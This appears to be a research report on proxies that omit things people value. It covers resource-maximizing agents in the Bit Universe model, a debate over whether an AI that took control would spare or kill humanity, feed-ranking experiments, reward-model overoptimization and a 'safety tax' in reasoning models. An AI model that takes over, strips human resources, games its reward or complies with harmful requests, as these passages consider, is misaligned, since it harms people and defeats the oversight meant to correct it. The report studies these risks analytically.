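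The result depends on the agent having a use for the energy. If its own region started as 1111, burning the people's bits would gain it nothing. If it had a single 0 to flip, it would burn one of their bits and have no reason to burn the other three. The paper's general result requires at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in the people's region. Under that condition, the agent burns all of the people's bits or all but one.

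Making the agent care about the people's region doesn't necessarily help. If it also values 1s there, it turns bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted the pattern 0110 lose it, because that pattern needs two 0s.

An agent leaves a region alone if stripping it takes more resources than it yields, if the agent has no better use for the yield, or if it cares enough about the region's present state. Theorem 3 covers agents that care only partly about that state. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δu, and the region's resources would add more than Δu elsewhere, every optimal plan still extracts something. In the example with four 0s, burning the people's bits gains the agent only 2, so it would leave them untouched if it attached a value of 3 to doing so, but burn them if it attached a value of 1.

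The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take resources from elsewhere and still strip Earth, so anyone who expects Earth to survive has to show that stripping it would use more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules in living things. By these figures, burning everything alive on a piece of land would yield only about ten days' worth of its sunlight. Most of what an agent could gain from the land is the continuing sunlight, and collecting it would displace people and forests.

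The paper acknowledges its model's limits. In the model, the agent finds the best plan no matter how hard it is to find, exists outside the world it acts on, and treats other agents as part of the environment. The theorems therefore describe what a perfect maximizer would do, and the paper does not establish when a real system with limited foresight would start to behave like one.

### Goals that can be satisfied

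An agent with a goal it can complete may stop gaining from more resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The system with a target of 15 widgets is more realistic, although it might still gain from spare capacity that makes its output steadier.

Some preferences of AI systems may also take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports that some existing models may prefer to keep a public voice through a blog after their developers retire them. It recommends satisfying such preferences, but not as a lasting solution, because it expects such systems to remain at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

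In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), institute researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agents that always seek more. One reason is commercial. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Another reason is that an agent with a modest target, such as making 15 widgets, might build an ambitious agent to meet it. That is possible, but the first agent could also meet the target by simply making the widgets.

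Yudkowsky also argues that training is likely to produce an agent with many separate preferences. Suppose it has a hundred, and 99 are easy to satisfy completely. If more energy always satisfies the last one a little more, the agent still has a use for every star. This argument is better than the one about successors because it requires only one preference without a limit.

Even so, the premise does little to help predict what a particular agent will do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but notes that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, controlling a port and controlling a mine each give an agent options that the other doesn't, and which is more useful depends on the agent's goals.

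### Knowledge, lives and matter

Some things people value are nonrival, such as mathematical proofs. An agent that takes over a library's land can keep a copy of every book using negligible storage, and may have a reason to, since the contents could be useful.

This exception is narrower than it looks, because few people care only that a copy of the proof exists. They also want someone to understand and enjoy it, and readers need food, air and somewhere to live. Honesty and friendship also need living people. So the premise that everything valuable depends on matter holds for most of what people care about, even though many of these things don't compete with one another.

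People don't necessarily need much matter. According to Yudkowsky's MIRI essay, a human body uses 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although crops would need many times more light energy than they deliver as food.

### The cost of converting matter

Physical limits don't do much to prevent matter from being converted to other uses in the long run. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. It cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that the maximum number of calculations a computer can do per second is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. Almost any matter could therefore be useful to an agent that wants to compute more. But Lloyd's result is an upper limit for an ideal machine and doesn't show how to build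 one or what the conversion would require.

An agent may also control only some resources. A system that schedules hospital shifts can't turn the car park into a data centre, even if more computing power would improve its schedules. The physical-resources argument applies to an agent that can reach nearly everything and overcome resistance. Until an AI system has that much power, whether it competes with a given omitted attribute depends on which inputs it controls, as with the drone's battery and memory card.

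### Earth's share of sunlight

A very capable agent would also have many resources beyond Earth. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, restates a popular argument that Earth has very little matter and energy compared with the rest of the solar system's asteroids, planets and moons, so a superintelligence that found Earth a problem could go elsewhere.

One can calculate how small Earth's share of the sunlight is. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

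πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

With R = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. An agent that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. In the content-recommendation example, protecting the first unit of diversity and well-being reduced the proxy by one per cent, a share more than 20 million times as large.

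Yudkowsky accepts the figure but denies that it makes Earth safe. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because it is a small part of his fortune. An agent that can easily spare a resource still needs a reason to give it up. The same reasoning applies in Theorem 1, where a complete maximizer gave up four units of an omitted attribute for 0.04 more of the proxy.

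Readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, disputed the analogy. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so predicting that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Others replied that he chose the causes, and that humanity is only one of countless things an AI could spend resources on.

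Another reader proposed a different comparison, in which you found a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault takes it over and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. You ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you don't starve. The reader thought Arnault would probably agree, because you are asking to keep what you had. This makes humanity less like a random stranger, but it still depends on Arnault having some sympathy for a founder he has ruined.

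### How much concern would be enough

The answer therefore depends on whether the agent's concern for people is exactly zero. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this in a 2023 comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He asked for a quantitative argument, starting with how many more resources an AI would gain by killing people. He thought the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50 per cent than 99. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 forum thread, he finds it plausible that AI systems will be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals.

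Christiano's position is compatible with Theorem 3. Both sides can agree that an agent spares people if its concern for them exceeds what it would gain from their resources, but they disagree about how likely such concern is. In this report's terms, Christiano suggests that human survival may be an attribute that the objective includes with a very small weight, rather than one it omits.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would mainly delay an agent's expansion from Earth into space. The delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that this would reduce the resources the agent eventually controls by well under a billionth. Storing people as computer simulations of their brains might take only a trillionth.

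Delay makes the sunlight figure less reassuring, because an agent that starts on Earth needs Earth's resources at the beginning, when it has few others. If it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, it loses about 0.4 per cent of everything it hopes to gain from a month's delay, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt lists such impatience among the reasons slight concern might not suffice. Competition between several AIs is another, since an AI that stopped to protect people could fall behind. An agent might also never act on so low a priority.

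Greenblatt guesses that slight concern is about 85 per cent likely, either because the AI cares or because others reward it for sparing people. When present, slight concern would still fail about 20 per cent of the time. With further adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at around 25 per cent and the expected share of people killed at around half. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so these numbers are useful mainly for locating the disagreement.

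A reader's comment under the Redwood Research notes helps show what "slight concern" has to mean. In its example, an AI loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, which might be a small fraction of the stars it could reach. The table compares this agent with one that, to spare people, would give up as much as a hundred-millionth of whatever it has, assuming that sparing them takes a billionth.

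| Stars within reach | Cost of sparing people | Agent that would pay up to 8 million stars | Agent that would pay up to a hundred-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1,000 stars | Spares them | Spares them |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million stars | Spares them | Spares them |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 billion stars | Does not | Spares them |
| 10²⁰ | 100 billion stars | Does not | Spares them |

The first agent's utility rises steadily with the number of stars, so its concern for people counts for less as the agent grows. The second agent behaves as if its utility were the logarithm of its resources, plus a small bonus for sparing people, so every doubling of its resources is worth the same to it and a billionth of them is never worth much. The argument from small shares therefore works only for the second kind of agent. Nobody knows which kind training would produce, and the reader who gave the example saw only about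 a 1 per cent chance that an AI would come to care about people in this way.

An agent may also care about the wrong thing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems could acquire slightly human-like preferences in many ways, most of which wouldn't give people even a slightly nice future. In the Bit Universe, for example, the agent valued the people's region but not the pattern they wanted. One commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asked why an AI with a tiny preference for protecting people couldn't also have a tiny preference for watching its enemies suffer.

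These objections weaken Christiano's case, but they don't establish that a very capable agent must compete for everything. If training produces a hundred miscellaneous preferences, as Yudkowsky suggests, one may have no limit, but another may be a genuine concern for people. Any preference without a limit gives the agent a use for more energy, while concern for people protects them only if it takes a suitable form and is strong enough to outweigh the agent's other uses for the resources they need.

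People could also die without any competition for their resources. *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, argues that humans would fight back, so industrial growth is unlikely to kill them passively unless they had lost all power almost at once. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. An AI that killed people to win a conflict would gain security from their deaths even if it had no use for their land or sunlight.

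Survival is also a low standard. Greenblatt notes that an agent with very slight concern for people might boil the oceans while keeping them alive in a shelter. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could give humanity a good future with a small share of resources, but would keep control of everything else. Slight concern could therefore protect human lives but not extend to wild forests, which would remain an omitted attribute and fall to zero.

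### Trade and comparative advantage

People might also protect themselves by being useful. The economist David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage* explains why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
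|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves an hour, even though its workers are faster at both jobs. In *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, Noah Smith draws an optimistic lesson from this law of comparative advantage, stressing that every person and every AI always has such an advantage at something.

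The law compares trading with not trading. It doesn't consider a Freedonia that could take Sylvania's land. Let G be what the stronger side gains from trade, V the value to it of the weaker side's resources, and K the cost of seizing them. If seizure ends the trade, an agent with no concern for the other side prefers to trade only when

G > V − K.

Suppose Sylvania's land would save Freedonia five hours. If conquest uses up the equivalent of two hours, Freedonia gains three by invading and only one by trading. If conquest uses up four and a half, Freedonia gains only half an hour by invading, so trade is better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with a model in which an agent cooperates only while it gains more by cooperating than by force. They were responding to the AI researchers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who had argued that the benefits of cooperation would lead intelligent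 systems to behave ethically.

As an agent becomes more capable, this balance is likely to shift against people. A more capable agent can probably do more with the land, which raises V, and can seize it more easily, which lowers K. It may also need less human help, which lowers G. *Comparative advantage and AI* offers a historical parallel in European settlers, who bought large tracts of land from Native Americans but took far more than they bought.

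Commenters disagree about how low K would fall. Under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a critic objected that the essay simply assumed an AI would lose nothing by killing people. Defenders replied that sufficiently advanced nanotechnology would make the loss practically zero. Earth's small value favours the critic, because if V is only a tiny share of the agent's resources, even a tiny risk of damage from a war could exceed it. Another commenter suggested that if an agent were known for betraying weaker partners, others might be reluctant to trade with it. That would raise K for as long as the agent thought it might meet other powerful agents.

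People could lose their livelihoods even if nobody seized anything. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, but not what anyone earns. Suppose an acre of land feeds one worker, who produces goods worth 10 a year, and the same acre under solar panels would power machines that produce goods worth 1,000. The worker still has a comparative advantage at something, but a company could pay far more than 10 to rent the acre, and the worker couldn't match that. Horses lost their work in a similar way after cars arrived, and people now keep far fewer of them, largely for entertainment.

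*AGI will not make labor worthless* answers this kind of argument with the example of professional chess players, who still have jobs although computers play better and cost much less. But audiences pay because they like to watch people play. The players and the remaining horses keep their place because someone prefers them, not because they can produce something more cheaply than a machine.

If the worker owned the acre, the solar company would have to pay to use it, and the worker could live well without producing anything. The property right would protect the worker only as long as the company, or the agent that runs it, had to respect it.

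## Attention in recommender systems

A social media feed mainly decides which posts appear on a screen and in what order, so it controls much less than an agent that could use up a planet's resources. Some of a feed's inputs are scarce and some are not, and the scarce ones don't all come out of the same budget. Even so, people often offer feeds as the clearest real case of a zero-sum proxy, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, where revenue and well-being share one fixed budget.

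### Slots, posts and minutes

Each position on the screen can hold only one post at a time, and there are far more posts than positions. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million daily users of X, formerly Twitter, write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred.

The more posts a feed can choose from, the less predicted *engagement* (clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time) it loses by requiring quality. The charity that chose among 1,000 schools gave up 0.20 standard deviations of score by requiring above-average curiosity. By the same formula, a feed choosing among a million posts would give up only 0.14 standard deviations of predicted engagement by requiring above-average quality, if the two were unrelated.

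*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Many of them had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, especially posts about politics or health. Several of the paper's authors work for LinkedIn or Pinterest, so it is partly the industry's own account, though this finding is unfavorable to the industry.

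Knowledge of the user is nonrival, since the same record of what someone has read can help predict both what they will click on and what they will later be glad to have seen. But collecting that knowledge uses scarce resources, because a survey question takes up a slot and a few seconds of the user's time. Platforms therefore survey only a small fraction of users and predict everyone else's answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated only weakly with the real answers, at about 0.2.

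Total time on the service isn't fixed either, because it depends partly on how posts are ordered. In 2020, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in roughly chronological order. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months. A better post in the top slot displaces another post, but it may also lengthen the visit or bring the user back the next day.

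### Engagement ranking and what users want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets Twitter ranked highest with those its users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 American users' engagement-ranked timelines and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

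| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political party, each by 0.24, and they made readers feel worse about that party by 0.17. They made readers angrier, but also slightly happier (by 0.12). Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and the ranking did worse than a plain list of recent posts only on political tweets.

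Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted. It contained less anger, more happiness and fewer tweets from the other party. Hostility fell almost entirely because the timeline had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Giving people what they ask for would therefore improve some omitted attributes but might harm others, such as exposure to opposing views. However, with only about twenty tweets available, users who would have welcomed civil posts from opponents may have had none to choose.

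This is good evidence that slots go to tweets people would rather not see. It is weaker evidence that showing those tweets was necessary to hold people's attention, because nobody used the third timeline, so how long people would have stayed on it is unknown.

A chronological list is also a flawed baseline. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Their ranked feeds already included some measures of quality.

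The conflict seems to come partly from the kinds of engagement the objective rewards. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about values such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

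Users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If arguments explain the mismatch, X could reduce it by changing those weights, without needing more feed slots or more of users' time. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested that explanation causally, and it rests on replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded.

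### Short tests and long ones

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change to a feed after testing it for one or two weeks. Several longer tests gave the opposite result from shorter ones.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse and removed some quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues collected both results second-hand, YouTube's from a company insider quoted in a book and Facebook's from leaked documents and another book.

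Notifications followed the same pattern. Meta's data scientists, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describe a test in which Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. These users visited less at first, but after a year they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number. At Instagram, engineers randomly dropped half of a set of eligible notifications to measure the effect of sending each one (Meta, 2022). Such measurements help cut notifications that interrupt people without bringing them back.

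*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), another summary of industry experience, puts the "half-life" of a ranking change at around a month, meaning that the number of daily users takes about that long to move halfway to its new level. Suppose a feed drops its most lurid posts. Each visit immediately becomes 5 per cent shorter, but people come to trust the feed more, and the number of visits eventually rises by 10 per cent, with a half-life of one month.

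| Time since the change | Number of visits | Total time on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | +2.8% | −2.4% |
| One month | +5.0% | −0.3% |
| Three months | +8.8% | +3.3% |
| One year | +10.0% | +4.5% |

A company that decided after two weeks would cancel the change and keep the lurid posts. Quality and time on the service compete in the top row of the table and rise together in the bottom row, although in both cases a slot given to one post is unavailable to any other.

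A short test can also make a harmful change look good. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves this for a model in which some users are more loyal than others. Suppose 100 casual and 100 devoted users join a service every month. Each month the service keeps half of its casual users and 95 per cent of its devoted ones, so it settles at 200 casual and 2,000 devoted users. A new ranking raises retention to 65 per cent for casual users and lowers it to 94 per cent for devoted ones. In a one-month test, the service keeps 2,010 of its 2,200 users instead of 2,000, which looks like a success. But the small monthly loss of devoted users compounds, and the service eventually settles at about 1,950 users, 11 per cent fewer than before.

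It is uncertain how often a longer test would reverse a decision. Participants in the discussions behind *Evaluating for the long term* disagreed about this, and some thought that the novelty of a change rarely affected the final choice. Companies also choose which results to publish, and a test in which higher quality permanently reduced use would be awkward to publish, so the published cases probably overstate how often higher quality increases use in the long run. However, most platforms give quality substantial weight in their rankings, which would be odd if they believed that this always drove users away. They may have other reasons, such as keeping advertisers and regulators happy.

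Better measurement can sometimes remove the wait. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey-based measure that predicted whether people would return the next day better than their clicks and likes did. Adding it to the ranking on a live platform improved engagement, retention and content quality within 14 days. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) makes a similar claim for short videos. According to Meta's figures, reported in Social Media Today, recommendations matched users' true interests 48.3 per cent of the time before the surveys and more than 70 per cent afterwards. Meta chose the measure and reported the result, so the size of that improvement deserves some caution. If gains like these are real, the earlier feeds could have had both higher quality and more engagement, but the companies lacked the information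 to achieve this.

### Feeds that outsiders redesigned

Researchers can now test other rankings without a platform's help by using browser extensions that rearrange the feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 people in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile political posts down some users' feeds and added such posts to others' for a week. Users who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Users who saw fewer also felt less anger and sadness while reading, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

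Time spent on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly. This could mean that hostile posts were taking slots in the feed without holding attention any better than their replacements, but the estimates were rough. Users who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2 per cent of posts, compared with 5.0 per cent in their control group. The study was too small to tell a difference of that size from chance, though it might well matter to a platform with a billion users.

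The largest test so far was also much longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts likely to interest both parties, or news from reliable sources. Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the 2020 model, was one of the researchers.

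| Outcome, average of the five alternatives | Change from the normal feed |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (polarization index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Users' reported experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No detectable effect |

Facebook's result fits a feed already on the frontier, where reducing hostility also reduces time spent somewhat. On X, however, four of the five alternatives appeared to increase time spent, so X could apparently have had both less hostility and more use. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has reached the point where social benefit and business interest conflict. X may not have been maximizing time spent, given how much weight its code puts on replies. The same kind of change had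 opposite effects on time spent on the two services, which makes it hard to defend any general claim that feeds are zero-sum.

The experiment also revealed a conflict between two outcomes that engagement leaves out. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened users' reported experiences by 0.068. News took up to 15 per cent of the feed, and people may have found it unpleasant or missed the posts it replaced. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization almost as much, by 0.042, without significantly worsening users' experiences. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes another field experiment, in which making extreme political users less prominent in the feed reduced hostile content without making the platform less enjoyable.

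All of these effects are small, perhaps partly because the extension Stray and colleagues used worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones. Changing a few thousand feeds also doesn't change the incentives of the people who write posts. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people who write angry posts to get attention might write something else. Stray and colleagues expect this would add to the benefit, but no experiment of this kind can measure it.

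For the same reasons, a test that finds no effect on well-being doesn't prove that feeds have none. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most tests to detect. Even a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between people who had a major new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

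Some effects may also outlast the feed that caused them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the ranked feed used X more (by 0.14 standard deviations) and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events (by 0.12). Neither well-being nor hostility between parties changed. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't reverse the political shift, probably because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on one's politics, but a company could not count on undoing it by later changing its ranking.

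### Time the platform doesn't count

Over a year, a better feed may benefit the platform and improve the quality of what people read. But it does so partly by getting them to spend more time on the platform, which leaves them less time for other things.

Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid randomly chosen users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phones to see how they spent the time instead. Users spent 39 per cent of the time they cut from Facebook away from the phone, 6 per cent on Instagram and Snapchat, and 55 per cent on other apps, games more than any other kind. They spent 29 per cent of the time they cut from Instagram offline. The researchers had an interest in figures like these, because they worked for Meta in an antitrust case in which Meta benefited from showing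 that Facebook competes with a wide range of activities. Random assignment and phone tracking are still better than asking people to remember how they spent their time.

If the same proportions hold when use rises, ten extra minutes a day on Facebook would take about four from offline life, or roughly 24 hours a year. The study doesn't divide these minutes between sleep, friends, work and waiting for a bus. The division matters a great deal because a feed can fill slack time, such as minutes at a bus stop, while displacing little else. Sleep and evenings with friends compete with the feed for the same hours, so any time the platform takes from them is a loss to the user.

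The platform's measures include none of this. By the end of the notification test, people were using Facebook more, and the data scientists counted that as a success alongside higher satisfaction. It may have been a success for many users, but someone who found the quieter Facebook so pleasant that they stayed up later would also have raised both figures. Extending the test from two weeks to a year corrects the mistake about notifications but still misses the lost sleep, because the company doesn't measure it.

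A platform could measure some of the attributes its objective omits. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that inserted reminder videos into a video feed and measured both nighttime and total app use. Night use is only a rough sign of lost sleep, since some people work late shifts, but a platform could include it in its objective now.

Courts sometimes make companies pay for the harm they cause to others. Moorhouse reports for the website LADbible that in March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had intentionally built addictive platforms that harmed a young woman's mental health, and she received $6 million. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable person with a serious injury. It is a poor way to compensate several hundred million people who each lose four minutes a day, even though the total loss may be larger.

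## Language models, coding agents and medical screening

A social media feed competes with a person's other activities for time. In language model training, the shared resource can instead be how far the model may move from its starting point, which developers usually limit. If several goals share that limit, progress on one can leave less room for the others.

### Distance from the starting model

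A language model gives every possible answer a probability. The *KL divergence* measures how far training has changed those probabilities. It is the average of

ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

over the answers that the trained model gives, where π(y) is its probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the starting model's. If the starting model gives a certain answer one time in 100 and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

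In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones without limiting divergence from the original model. As the divergence grew, the score from the large reward model first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggested viewing divergence as "a resource to be spent". Generating n answers and keeping the best one uses ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, used far more.

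In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the true reward as normally distributed across answers, with standard deviation σ. If the divergence is at most K, the average true reward can rise by at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 8, the maximum gain is 4.

Similar arithmetic shows how two goals share the budget. Suppose the accuracy and warmth of the starting model's answers are jointly normal and uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. Raising average accuracy by a and average warmth by b then takes at least (a² + b²)/2 nats. A limit of 8 nats therefore means a² + b² ≤ 16, which has the same form as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's limit on the four attributes of a feed.

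| Correlation between accuracy and warmth | Change in accuracy, rewarding accuracy alone | Change in warmth, rewarding accuracy alone | Change in each, rewarding both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4 | +2 | +3.46 |
| 0 | +4 | 0 | +2.83 |
| −0.5 | +4 | −2 | +2.00 |

In the middle row, the two goals compete, because rewarding warmth as well as accuracy reduces the gain in accuracy from 4 to 2.83. But if the developer doesn't reward warmth, it stays at the starting model's average rather than falling to a minimum. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because making the answers colder would also use up budget, as pushing the feed's attributes below zero did.

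In the bottom row, warmth does fall, because the starting model's more accurate answers tend to be colder. The developer could hold warmth at its old level and still raise accuracy by 3.46, about an eighth less than the gain when warmth is allowed to fall.

The goals share a limited number of nats only if the developer fixes the total. Many developers instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each nat the model moves. Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated and the penalty is 0.25 per nat. A model that earns one unit of reward per unit of accuracy then raises accuracy by 4, which takes 8 nats. If warmth earns the same reward, the model raises both by 4 and moves 16 nats. The goals begin to compete when the developer decides that 16 nats is too far and raises the penalty to bring the total back to 8.

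Part of a fixed budget may also be useless to one goal. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain in true reward also depends on how much people's preferences reveal. If people make M comparisons between answers, and a fraction p of these is relevant to any given prompt, K in the formula can't usefully exceed ln(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and a fraction of 1 per cent, the limit is 8.7 nats. A developer who allows 12 could use the other 3.3 for a second goal without reducing the true gain on the first. Without such direction, an optimizer may use them on the reward model's errors.

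Divergence is a less straightforward resource than money, though. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a model use up divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A tight limit on divergence can also favour crude improvements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models allowed little divergence relied more on simple features of an answer, such as its length.

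Training on one task can also make a model worse at other tasks not included in the objective. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this forgetting depended on how far the model diverged from the starting model, measured on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in these experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker correlation of 0.52, which would account for only about 27 per cent of the variation. Some models in that study diverged further from the starting model but forgot less.

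Both studies found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution nearest the starting model, while imitation can end up far from it. So the training method may be why an ability was lost, and a developer could sometimes keep that ability without giving up any of the new skill.

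### The safety tax

A *reasoning model* is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training a model to reason affected its refusals of harmful requests, and how then training it to refuse affected its reasoning. For the safety training they used 1,000 examples, either all with a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal or all with a long chain of reasoning. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, with accuracy averaged over three maths and science tests.

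| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The second row is a clear case of an omitted attribute falling. After training on reasoning problems, the model helped with harmful requests more than three times as often, although nobody had trained it to do so. Two other models from the same base changed in the same direction, one to 50.7 per cent and the other to 29.5 per cent.

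Restoring the refusals then damaged the model's reasoning, and training on short refusals left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss the *safety tax* and describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when training follows this order.

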